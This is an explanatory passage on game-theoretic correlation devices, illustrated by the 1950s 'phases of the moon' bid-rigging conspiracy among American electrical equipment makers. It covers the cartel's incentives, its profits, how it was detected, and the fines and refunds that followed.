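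A list like this is an example of what *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) calls a correlation device, which gives teammates recommendations only before the game starts. A communication device also gives them recommendations during play. The difference matters in games with several moves, where teammates may see different things along the way. They can use the secret list to act together, but not to learn what a teammate has just seen.

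### The phases of the moon

American makers of heavy electrical equipment rigged bids in the 1950s with a schedule that became known as the "phases of the moon". According to the Ohio Attorney General's *The Legal Side of the Moon* (2017), the firms that used it were General Electric, Westinghouse, Allis-Chalmers, I-T-E Circuit Breaker and Federal Pacific. The moon's phase on the date of the bid determined which firm would bid low, and the others bid slightly more. Because the low bidder kept changing, the firms appeared to be competing.

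Time's *The Great Conspiracy*, a report on the sentencing, says only that each firm knew when to bid high or low and took its turn bidding low. The moon may therefore have been little more than a name for a rotating schedule. Either way, each firm could look up its turn separately.

The schedule depended heavily on prior agreement, because the firms couldn't work out from the moon what price to quote, how much higher the losing bids should be or how much business each firm should get. The Ohio Attorney General counts 25 meetings between November 1958 and October 1959. For sealed government bids on switchgear assemblies, the firms agreed to give General Electric 42 per cent of the market, far more than the 20 per cent it would have received from an equal split among five.

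Some of the firms may also have accepted the arrangement unwillingly. In *Commonwealth Edison Co. v. Allis-Chalmers Mfg. Co.* (1965), a suit for damages, I-T-E alleged that the larger manufacturers had used economic pressure to force it into the conspiracy. I-T-E was trying to avoid liability, so it had a reason to say this.

The firms also had more reason to disobey their cue than drivers in Chicken do. A driver who loses the coin toss wants to swerve, but a firm that is supposed to lose a contract can gain by undercutting the winner, so it will follow the schedule set by the moon only if it expects enough profit from later contracts. Suppose each contract brings a profit of 20 and five firms take strict turns. A firm that undercuts slightly gets almost 20 at once, but the others may then compete until nobody makes a profit. The firm that has just won has the longest wait for its next turn,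 and it does better to keep to the schedule only if it values each contract at least about 86 per cent as much as the one before.

Manufacturers later claimed that cheating had kept their agreements from raising prices. Lean, Ogur and Rogers (1984) tested this in *Does Collusion Pay...Does Antitrust Work?* with profit data for eight electrical products, allowing for other influences such as market share and unexpected changes in demand. Profits as a share of sales were about two percentage points higher in 1957–59, during the conspiracy, than in the years after it. The difference was more than ten points for circuit breakers and more than three for insulators, but turbine generators were less profitable during the conspiracy. Some of the agreements therefore seem to have worked, though these figures don't separate the effect of the lunar schedule from that of the meetings. Agreements could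 also collapse, as in the "white sale" of 1955, when prices fell sharply and the meetings stopped in at least some markets.

Lean and colleagues also cite research finding that conspiracies with few firms tended to rotate the low bid, while those with many tended to quote identical prices. Identical prices turned out to be more conspicuous. Time's *Rigging the Bids?* reports that the investigation began after the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, complained about identical bids for generating equipment. Rotation avoids identical bids but can leave a detectable pattern. If the firms really did follow the moon, an investigator who suspected it could have checked the list of winners against an almanac.

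Buyers, including private utilities, cities and federal agencies, paid more because of the conspiracy, and presumably so did the people who bought electricity from them. The Tennessee Valley Authority paid $34 per kilowatt for one turbine generator. The price of similar machines later fell to about $14, although Time attributes the drop partly to foreign competition. The court fined 29 companies a total of $1,787,000 and sent seven executives to jail for 30 days. Buyers won much larger sums in refunds. In *Competition and Collusion in Electrical Equipment Markets* (1982), Lean, Ogur and Rogers estimate that the refunds reduced the manufacturers' after-tax income by more than $150 million.
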